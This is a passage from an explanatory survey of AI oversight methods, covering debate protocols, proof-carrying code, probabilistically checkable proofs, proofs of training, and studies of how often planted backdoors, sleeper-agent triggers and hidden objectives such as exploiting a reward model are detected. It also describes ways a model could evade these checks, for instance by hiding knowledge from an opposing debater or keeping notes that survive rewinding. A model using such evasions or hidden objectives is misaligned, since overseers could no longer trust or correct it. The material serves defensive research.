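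Conditional probabilities also made arguments look sturdier than they are. Suppose a conclusion needs a majority of 99 subclaims to be true, and all 99 are. If Bob's error on each subclaim is below 1% regardless of how the earlier ones came out, the probability that he gets the majority wrong is below 10⁻⁷⁰. But Bob can instead say that there is a 1% chance that all 99 are false together. Each marginal probability is still only 1% off, but the conclusion is now 1% off too. Using conditional probabilities therefore let the first version wrongly assume that errors shrink on the way up to the conclusion, with ρ below 1.

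### What the corrected theorem guarantees

The depth d of a debate is the number of times Alice splits a claim before the judge answers. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and every step is ρ-stable, her expected reward for being honest is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), no matter how much computing power Bob has. Theorists call this kind of guarantee *completeness*.

The other half of the theorem, *soundness*, limits what Alice can gain by lying. Whatever strategy she adopts, Bob has one that keeps her average reward below c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin Bob can shrink by doing more work. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a fragile argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice, though it can make an honest one lose.

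Bob can need a lot of computation. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, an honest Alice can expect a reward of 1/4,096, and η has to be below 1/40,960 to ensure that she earns less if she gets 10% of the questions wrong. The theorem gives Bob a circuit whose size is of order q·2^(3q)·nd²/η², where n is the length of the question, and lets him consult Alice's strategy at every gate. If each claim has ten subclaims (q = 10), the size is about 4 × 10²⁰ times n, ignoring constant factors. If each has 99, the factor 2^(3q) alone is above 10⁸⁹, because Bob has to keep track of every combination of true and false subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small fixed number and describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but this comparison is about how the effort grows and leaves out constants that can be very large.

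The proof doesn't give a practical way to find Bob's strategy either. It starts with a poor forecast and corrects it wherever Alice could distinguish it from the truth. Each correction uses the right answers, which nobody has in the cases where debate is needed. So the theorem shows that a good enough Bob of this size exists, but training still has to find his strategy.

The guarantee also assumes that Alice can't hide what she knows from Bob. Suppose she made the large number herself by multiplying two secret primes, and argues that it has no factors. Bob gives each of ten intervals a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. Alice picks the interval she knows contains it, says Bob is too confident in her subclaim, and collects a large reward for exposing her own lie. In the theorem, Bob can prevent this by consulting Alice's strategy to see which interval she would pick. When a reader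 of the forum post raised the problem, Irving replied that the two systems have to be similar and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or her context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Choosing subclaims at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published simpler rules in October 2026. Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, who helped to design prover-estimator debate, are the other two authors. Bob no longer estimates anything. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random:

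1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must lead to her conclusion under the agreed rule, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ from the rule and her answers. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and Alice has to split that one.
4. After d levels, the judge answers the remaining subclaim directly. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

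In one example, an AI system has written a social-science paper and claims that one of the paper's statistical assumptions is justified. The debaters agree to accept this if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a one-in-four chance of picking one she is wrong about. The factor ρ is 66/17, or about 4.

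If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim of support would overturn the majority. Bob can ignore the 49 papers that Alice concedes don't support her, but if he checks one of the other 50 at random, he has a one in 50 chance of finding the false claim. He would have to check all 50 to be sure.

The difference grows quickly with depth. One paper's correctness may depend on 99 further subclaims, which may have subclaims of their own. If Alice's top-level answer is wrong, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate.

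| What Alice claims at every level | False subclaims she needs for a wrong conclusion | ρ | ρ⁵, for a debate of depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 50 | about 2 | about 32 |
| 66 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 17 | about 4 | about 1,024 |
| 50 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 312.5 million |
| All 99 hold, and all are necessary | 1 | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

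In the second row, about 4,700 debates are enough to catch a lie with 99% probability. Checking the whole argument would mean judging 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) subclaims at the bottom level. Alice doesn't have to write them all out either, since in each debate she answers only 99 subclaims at each of the five levels.

Bob doesn't need to know any social science to do this. He only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her subclaims, so it doesn't matter if the false ones are infeasible to find. It also doesn't matter if Alice knows which ones are false, because she can't influence his random choice. The calculation is easy for a majority vote, but an arbitrary rule over q subclaims can have nearly 2^q sensitive sets to consider, so Bob's calculation could also become infeasible when claims have many subclaims.

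### No rules of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the overseer must ask the human judge at least on the order of ρᵈ questions. This holds even if the overseer sees Alice's whole argument laid out as a tree, has an honest Bob to help, and can ask Alice anything.

The proof compares two possible judges whose answers differ only on a small set of questions, just large enough to overturn Alice's conclusion. An overseer who never asks about anything in that set gets the same answers from both judges, so can't tell whether her conclusion is right. If every step in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the set can always be chosen so that m questions hit it with probability at most m/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an overseer who wants to be right 99% of the time therefore needs at least 1,004 questions.

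The lower bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge answers at most one question. The bound also counts the answers Bob works out himself by predicting the judge, and in doubly-efficient debate Bob has to go through the whole argument.

The bound assumes that no two questions at the bottom of the tree are the same, and that human judgement is a black box whose workings nobody can use. Theorists have found similar limits for other black boxes. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no short argument, even an interactive one, can in general establish the results of computations that query a random function. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the intuition that a verifier has to check every answer from the black box if the output depends on all of them being right.

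Real human judgement is more regular than that. Someone who has seen a person's answers to a thousand questions can often guess the next one, so rules that use this regularity might need fewer questions. The strongest known methods would require something like the judge's source code, which Li and colleagues think is implausible for a human. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about judges would be enough.

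### The price for arguments that need every step

A deductive proof needs every step to hold. If Alice splits it into q parts at each of d levels, ρ is q and ρᵈ is qᵈ, the number of steps in the whole proof. Choosing different splits doesn't help. A proof with a million steps can have six levels of ten parts each, or about 20 levels of two. With two parts per level, ρ is only 2, so the proof would pass almost any limit on sensitivity. But Bob's chance of reaching a single false step would still be about one in a million, so the debate would save nothing over checking each step.

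Barnes made a similar point about the first version of prover-estimator debate in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that any argument in which errors can accumulate "is out", including proofs that require every step to be correct. Barnes also thought the protocol didn't solve the original examples, such as the physics questions. Barnes and Christiano had wanted a way to tell honest but fragile arguments from dishonest ones, which a rule that excludes both doesn't provide.

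Li and colleagues call the restriction natural when an argument depends on fuzzy human judgement. They say people should be very suspicious of a conclusion that rests on many such judgements and would change if any one of them did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the stability requirement to a common practice in meta-analysis, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see how much the conclusion changes. Chen and colleagues, who study protocols with only one AI system, argue independently that an output isn't very meaningful if a few human errors would change it.

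The judges' small errors also add up. If they assess each of 1,000 necessary steps correctly 99.9% of the time, and their errors are independent, they get every step right only about 37% of the time, so even a debate that reproduced their verdict perfectly would be unreliable.

Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people about each step and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes by the judges, but it doesn't reduce the checking a debate needs. Suppose each of the 1,000 steps rests on 99 answers. Alice needs only 50 false answers about the same step to get a false majority. If Bob picks one of the 99,000 answers at random, he finds a false one about once in 1,980 tries, compared with once in 1,000 before. Brown-Cohen and Irving had proposed a similar vote, over independent pieces of evidence, to make arguments stable. Their vote worked in the first version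 because the conditional definition prevented errors from concentrating on one step.

Extra answers also don't help if people tend to make the same mistake. A reader asked what would happen if judges always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Irving replied that such a bias could make the full argument unsafe even if judges checked every branch, so checking it faster wouldn't solve the problem. Irving was particularly worried about AI systems doing safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

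### Mathematics and code

The case against fragile arguments is much weaker in mathematics. Each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a proof can depend on every one of a million steps and still be reliable. But formal proofs don't need a debate, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step without human judgement.

Formal proofs can be made robust. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem. Under this theorem, anyone with a proof of a statement in NP can rewrite it so that a verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. If the statement is false, the verifier rejects any supposed proof at least half the time, and 20 independent checks reduce the chance of accepting it to at most about one in a million. In effect, the rewriting spreads any error over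 much of the proof. This works because the verifier knows the rules that connect the steps. Nobody can do it in general when the steps are a black box's answers.

The rules therefore do the most harm to arguments that fall between formal proof and loose evidence, such as an informal mathematical argument that nobody has translated for a proof checker, or a long physics derivation that uses some intuition. Each step may be close to certain, and an expert might quickly notice a false one, but the conclusion still depends on every step.

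Barnes suggests that debate rules should distinguish between fragile arguments according to what the debaters know. In a proof that the primality test works, mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, so Bob could find a false step if there were one. He couldn't do so in the debate about factors, so it would be reasonable to trust the proof and reject the argument about factors. But ρ can be just as large for both, because it depends only on how the conclusion follows from the subclaims. Li and colleagues likewise ask whether new rules could overcome their barrier by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

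Whether an argument about software is robust depends on the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should defend her code with many tests. Bob may doubt that any one test proves much, but together the tests can make it likely that the program behaves as intended. Such an argument can be robust if the claim is that the program handles most ordinary payments correctly, since a few bad tests wouldn't change the conclusion.

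If Alice claims that no payment triggers a backdoor, her argument is fragile however she presents it. She can split the program into 1,000 functions and argue that each is harmless, but a single harmful function would make the conclusion false, so ρ is 1,000. Tests don't help, because they would almost certainly miss a trigger protected by a hash. The fragility comes from the claim itself rather than from careless reasoning, so distrusting fragile arguments doesn't tell the overseer whether the program has a backdoor. A formal proof may settle the question if somebody can state the requirement precisely. Otherwise, an honest Alice may be unable to win the debate with a reasonable amount of work, even when the program is clean.

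### Average cases, worst cases and training

The October rules give stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate for the same class of stable arguments.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Random choice of subclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Where honesty pays | On average over many questions | On every individual question |
| Bob's strategy | Depends on Alice's strategy | The same against every Alice |
| What Bob needs to know | Roughly what Alice knows | How the conclusion depends on the subclaims |
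| Type of equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice moving first | Dominant strategies |

Under an average-case guarantee, training can reward Alice for answering nearly all questions correctly even if she gets a few wrong. This may be acceptable if her mistakes are random, but a system with a backdoor could answer everything correctly except the rare questions that matter to the attacker. Under the October rules, a wrong answer to any question has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of being caught in each debate, but the overseer still has to run enough debates on that question to catch it.

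In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. Prover-estimator debate needs this order because Bob tailors his forecasts to a particular Alice, and a Bob who defeats one dishonest Alice may lose to another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training. A *dominant strategy* is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other player does. Under the October rules, an honest Alice with a correct and stable argument wins against every Bob, and Bob's random choice works against every dishonest Alice if they repeat the debate often enough. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't tested it.

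The first attempt to train models with the prover-estimator rules went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long texts, with larger commercial models as the judge. In the main experiment, Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60% without a clear upward trend, while Alice's rewards were mostly negative and her behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, her subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob rated nearly everything close to 50%.

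Guan and Hou say that this failure doesn't refute the theory, and they never tested obfuscated arguments. Their debates were shallow and their models very small by 2026 standards, so the failure is little evidence about whether stronger models could learn to play well. It does confirm that training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium that exists in theory.

Stronger models have done better in experiments on debate more generally. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues its case to the judge. Debate helped more than consultancy on questions about code, logic and mathematics, but only if the judge was capable enough. Barnes wants such experiments to test whether well-trained human judges who engage deeply with the arguments reach the right answer very reliably, which is a higher bar than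 whether debate beats another method by a significant margin.

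## Demanding a proof of correctness instead of searching for faults

In a debate, the overseer catches a false claim only if a debater or a random choice picks out a false step. The overseer can instead require anyone who supplies a program to also supply a proof that it has no flaw of a stated kind, and reject programs that come without one. Hiding a flaw well then doesn't help the planter, because a false claim has no valid proof, even if finding the flaw would take 10⁴⁸ years. But the overseer will also reject programs from honest builders who have a sound program but no way to prove it.

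George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this idea in 1996 as *proof-carrying code*. An operating system publishes a safety rule, such as "never read memory outside your own block", and anyone who wants to run code inside the system attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the rule. Suppose the code reads entry i of a 100-entry table. The proof might use the fact that an earlier instruction stops the program unless i is between 0 and 99. A small program checks that each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by fixed logical rules, and that the last line is the required claim about this code.

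If a language model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models.

### Twenty person-years and 123 libraries

Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow. One of the best-known is the proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the central program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

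Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the formal-methods company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*), about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of the library proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to check for failures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program is proved to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or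 a failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of testing could establish this. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and to the parts of each library that the tests reach.

OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the libexpat library. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library meets its published standard, which is closer to what the seL4 team did.

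All the no-crash proofs are about compiled machine code, which matters because a tampered compiler could plant a flaw that doesn't appear in the source code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for working with compiled programs. That project produced a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

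### A proof is only as good as its specification

A proof that the payment program never crashes wouldn't rule out the backdoor, because the program can approve a forged payment and then exit normally. To rule out the backdoor, the customer has to demand a proof of a more specific claim, such as "the program approves a payment only if the payment passes every fraud rule". That claim has no valid proof as long as a trigger exists. But somebody has to write the fraud rules in a formal language, and a planter who gets that job can put an exception in the rules instead of the program.

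In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

In mathematics, checking the specification can be easy. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a proof completed by AI agents. After the proof checker Lean accepted it, a separate tool confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Few programs have a trusted reference statement like that, and nobody knows how to write one for a claim such as "this model gives honest advice".

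### Spreading an error over the whole proof

Lean has to check every line of a proof. Under the PCP theorem, a verifier can instead read a few random places, because the builder first rewrites the proof so that a single error affects most of it.

A tiny calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the builder claims that 3 × 4 = 12 and 5 × 6 = 30, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The builder finds a straight line through each column of numbers, so that x = 1 gives the first step and x = 2 gives the second:

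- The first factors, 3 and 5, lie on A(x) = 2x + 1.
- The second factors, 4 and 6, lie on B(x) = 2x + 2.
- The results, 12 and 30, lie on C(x) = 18x − 6.

If both steps are right, A(x)B(x) − C(x) is zero at x = 1 and x = 2, so it is a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2). Here it equals 4(x − 1)(x − 2). The builder publishes the values of A, B and C at all 101 points, along with the multiplier 4. The verifier picks a random x and checks that A(x)B(x) − C(x) = 4(x − 1)(x − 2).

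Now suppose the builder claims that 5 × 6 = 31. The line C(x) becomes 19x − 7, and A(x)B(x) − C(x) becomes (x − 1)(4x − 9), which is not a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2). Whatever multiplier the builder publishes, the two sides are different quadratics and agree at no more than two of the 101 points, so one random check exposes the error at least 98% of the time.

For a million steps, the lines become polynomials of degree up to 999,999, and the multiplier becomes a polynomial too. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about 200 million, one false step still shows up at about 99% of the points, and the verifier reads only four numbers for each check. A full construction also needs tests that the published values come from polynomials of low degree and that each result is copied correctly into every later step that uses it.

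The trick depends on having a formula for each step. At x = 57, the verifier has to work out 14 × 15, which is easy even though that product appears in neither step. If a person had instead settled each step by judging whether a study has a methodological flaw, the entry at x = 57 would be a numerical blend of two studies, which nobody could judge.

Chen and colleagues proved that one query is enough if the black box follows a low-degree polynomial, and so also has answers at points between its original inputs. A database can be extended this way, but no one knows how to do the same for a person's judgement.

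### Robust computations and a single AI system

Chen and colleagues' other protocols, from July 2026, allow arbitrary human answers but require the computation to be robust. A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong, so 1/ε has much the same role as ρ in debate. A false conclusion then requires many wrong answers, and random checks can find one of them. The overseer needs only one AI system and doesn't have to assume that one of two debaters is honest.

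If the questions are fixed in advance, the protocol works as follows:

1. The AI system works out every question and answer, and keeps the list.
2. It gives an interactive proof that its conclusion follows from the list. To finish checking this proof, the overseer has to see a few entries.
3. The AI system supplies those entries, and the overseer puts the same questions to the human judge.
4. The AI system proves that it derived those questions correctly from the original input.

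The last two steps force the AI system to supply the true entries. A false conclusion doesn't follow from the true list, or from any list that differs from it in at most a fraction ε of places, so the check in step 2 almost certainly fails.

To reduce the chance of accepting a false conclusion to 2^(−σ), the overseer has to ask the judge on the order of σ/ε questions. If ε is 0.1 and σ is 20, that is about 200 questions, ignoring constant factors, for a one-in-a-million chance of error. If 10% of the answers on a fixed list are wrong, 132 random checks are enough to find a wrong one with the same certainty. Both numbers stay the same whether the conclusion rests on ten thousand human answers or ten billion.

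The overseer has to ask more questions when later ones depend on earlier answers. The AI system could then choose between several slightly different lists after learning which entries the overseer wants to see. To prevent this, the system has to send checksums of its answers at the start. With d levels of dependence, the number of questions grows by a factor of about d, so five levels would take about 1,000 questions in the example. A cryptographic version avoids this factor by having the AI system commit to its list with a hash, but is secure only if the system can't find two lists with the same hash.

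The overseer also needs an exact description of the computation. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when people can't say how to perform the task at all. The protocol doesn't help with fragile claims either, such as the claim that no payment triggers a backdoor.

### Rewinding the model

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking by letting an overseer save an AI model's state and restore it later. The model computes a long encoded proof but doesn't send it. The overseer saves the model's state at that point, asks for one entry of the proof, restores the state and asks for another. The model can't adapt its second answer to the first question, because the restored copy never received that question.

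This makes the unsent proof as binding as a written one without cryptography. Guan and colleagues see avoiding cryptography as an advantage now that AI is putting hardness assumptions under closer scrutiny. But the guarantee fails if the model can save notes for later somewhere the overseer doesn't also restore.

In their experiment, a small image classifier replaced the human judge. Given six pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit, it predicted whether the digit was, for example, a 5. Each computation took a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on random six-pixel samples of one picture, using between 256 and 67 million samples. Typically, 30% to 32% of the predictions could be wrong without changing the result.

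For an error probability below 2⁻⁴⁰, the overseer needed a median of 74 to 80 queries at every size. Simple sampling predicts a similar number, since a wrong answer would pass 77 random checks with probability 0.69⁷⁷, or about 2⁻⁴¹. At the largest size, the full computation would have needed 840,000 times as many queries as the overseer made. Producing the proof took about 60 times as long as the computation, but the classifier's answers came from a stored table. The ratio would be smaller if each answer took longer to compute.

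Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the overseer could have estimated these votes equally well by sampling about as many answers without any proof. The experiment therefore shows what the protocol requires, but not that it helps. The protocol should have an advantage when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, but the experiment included neither kind of computation.

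### Do flawless programs always have short proofs?

If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, some flawless programs have no short proof of correctness. The Alignment Research Center has asked whether a weaker kind of evidence might always exist. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

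ARC's conjecture is about *reversible circuits*, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so that anyone could run the circuit backwards. Each circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Say that C has property Z if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

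- for every circuit C with property Z, V accepts C with some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts with no π at all.

Property Z would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each produces an output ending in n zeros with probability about 2^(−n). If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of its inputs, the chance that none of them does is

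(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n),

which is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits do have the property for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. Under the conjecture, anyone who knew the reason could write enough of it down for V to check.

A simple construction connects property Z to backdoors. It turns any program that outputs 1 on its triggers and 0 on everything else into a reversible circuit that flips its last n bits unless its first n bits are a trigger. This circuit has property Z exactly when the program has no trigger. If V never accepted a circuit that lacks the property, it could certify every trigger-free program, and NP would equal coNP.

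ARC avoids that conclusion by requiring V to reject only 99% of random circuits. V may then accept some circuits that lack property Z, so its acceptance is evidence rather than proof. This is a serious weakness against a planter, who can search for a circuit that V wrongly accepts instead of picking one at random.

The conjecture is unproved, and ARC expects that, if true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. ARC discarded an earlier version partly because V could satisfy it by running the circuit on random inputs, and ARC accepts that a similar trick might make the current version trivial. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, said in a reply to a reader that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had the property. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one further assumption, the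 conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so refuting any of those would also count against the original.

Only some of the researchers who have discussed the underlying intuition with ARC share it. According to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and its research agenda partly depends on it, but nobody there had worked on it directly for a while. If the conjecture turns out to be false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks' behaviour always has this kind of explanation, and change direction.

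### Proving how a model was trained

Nobody can write a formal specification of good behaviour for a language model, but a client can specify how to train one. The trainer would then have to prove that the weights came from an agreed procedure and agreed data. Because a trainer can hide a backdoor in the random numbers, the proof has to cover those as well. One way to arrange this is:

1. The trainer publishes hashes of the code and the data, so that neither can change later.
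2. A public source that neither side can predict or influence, such as a lottery draw, supplies the random bits.
3. The trainer runs the code on the data with those bits, and proves that the published weights are the result.

If the trainer saw the random bits first, they could adjust the data to suit the bits. The client also has to limit how often the trainer can start again, since the trainer could otherwise discard results until they got one they wanted.

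| Planted flaw | How it enters | Does this proof exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cosine and ReLU backdoors | The trainer's random draw | Yes |
| Collisions that only the trainer knows | The trainer's random draw | The collisions remain, but the trainer can't feasibly find one |
| A signature check, or cryptographic functions written into the weights | Changes outside the agreed training | Yes |
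| Poisoned examples | The training data | No, unless somebody vets the data |

For the first two rows, the client may not need a proof. Training never adjusts the random first layer of those networks, so the client can recompute that layer from the public bits and compare it with the one in the delivered model. In most models, training changes every weight, so the proof has to cover the whole training run.

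A client who doesn't control the trainer's computers can't rewind anything on them, so such a proof would probably have to use cryptography, and would then depend on hardness assumptions of its own. With a 60-fold overhead like the one in the digit experiment, proving a training run would also take as much computation as dozens of ordinary runs.

A check that takes less computation is for the trainer to save the model at regular intervals and for the verifier to rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training. But if the trainer tampered with one stretch out of 10,000, rerunning 100 of them would catch the tampering only 1% of the time.

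Even a complete proof doesn't protect the client from flaws in the agreed data. If the trainer used a secret key to select the examples and labelled them all correctly, Kaneko's theorem about poisoned labels doesn't apply, and the client would find nothing wrong by checking the examples one at a time.

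## How often planted flaws are found in practice

The impossibility theorems concern flaws hidden as well as anyone knows how to hide them. Most saboteurs would probably use simpler methods, so an inspector who can't catch every possible flaw might still catch most of the flaws people actually plant. To measure this, researchers plant flaws themselves and count how many an inspector finds.

### Backdoors in code

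The best-known planted backdoor of recent years was in xz Utils, compression software that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version that let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux machines through SSH, the standard service for remote logins. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. About five weeks later, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed during unrelated speed tests that SSH logins were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published the finding before the new version reached most stable Linux releases.

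The xz backdoor ran a command only if it came with a valid digital signature, much like the signature-based backdoor for machine-learning models. Researchers who have all the code can't produce a command that the original backdoor would accept. But the signature check didn't hide the code, or the half second that the code added to each login.

Measuring a detection rate requires a known number of planted flaws. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest in which seven AI systems searched open-source programs for vulnerabilities that the organisers had inserted. Together they found 54, about four fifths of the total. AI systems have since found hundreds of accidental bugs while proving that open-source libraries don't crash, but nobody knows how many similar bugs they missed elsewhere.

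*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how detection changes with the abilities of an attacker model and a guard model. The attacker adds a backdoor to one of 225 solutions to programming-contest problems and names an input that triggers it. The altered program must still pass its original tests but give a wrong answer on the trigger. The guard then reads the code, with the comments removed, and says whether it contains a backdoor. The majority of five such verdicts decides the outcome.

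Fourteen language models played both attacker, writing backdoors, and guard, looking for them. Even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest guards. Attackers improved faster than guards as general ability rose, but only because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Guards were no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it.

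Engels and colleagues measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. A 400-point gap means people should prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. At that gap, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed in the backdoor game 10.0% of the time. This allows for oversight in stages, with a trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the fourteen models' ratings spanned only 274 points.

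The models date from early 2025 or before, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The rules also didn't penalise false alarms, so a guard that flagged every program would never have lost.

### Flaws and triggers in models

False alarms are a large part of the result in a November 2026 test of medical models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, four to predict death within six months and four to predict death or dependency. They then made 24 flawed copies. Each copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary threshold. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could only query the models and did not know which were flawed.

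The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, and when it found the flaw, it almost always listed it first. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. But the auditor also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that a program could check failed a test that the researchers had set in advance. Most of these failures described real but small irregularities, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. In 21 of 24 runs on clean models, the auditor listed at least one problem.

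These flaws were fairly easy to find. The planted subgroups covered 6% to 13% of patients, so about 50 random queries would almost always include a member. The instructions also described the three kinds of problem to look for. Liu and Yang wrote a simple script that found all 24 flaws. The same audit would have found nothing in a model with the signature-based backdoor, which no efficient inspector can detect through queries.

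Triggers in language models are much harder to find. In a 2023 contest, participants received suspect models and the malicious text each could produce, and had to reconstruct the phrases that triggered that text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best methods scored about 0.17 for similarity to the true triggers, while random guesses scored 0.14.

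Later methods do better when the planter has used ordinary poisoning. A Microsoft scanner tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it memorised in training, then looks for strings that recur in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a fixed response to their trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The paper also notes that misbehaviour can be recognised without finding the trigger. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave on a trigger, and simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could tell almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave.

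*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for finding a backdoor's trigger without running the model. It ranks every word fragment in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked fragment was part of the trigger. The method failed on all 16 models where the attacker had adapted to it. On the eight models where the attacker used random noise to mislead the method, the backdoor still worked every time.

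### Looking for a hidden objective

A model can also have a hidden objective, which may influence many of its answers without any single trigger. Researchers study such objectives with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a model to have a secret and another team tries to discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues organised a game with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in the process that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it.

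AI agents can play the same game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The most useful tools were a search engine for the training data and methods for interpreting the model's internal activity.

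A saboteur is unlikely to hand over incriminating training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar game in which the auditor had no access to the training data. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, that all came from one hidden motive. The auditor identified the motive less than 3% of the time with older interpretability tools, and 12% to 15% with a new tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. The translations are sometimes wrong, so auditors have to confirm any findings by other means.

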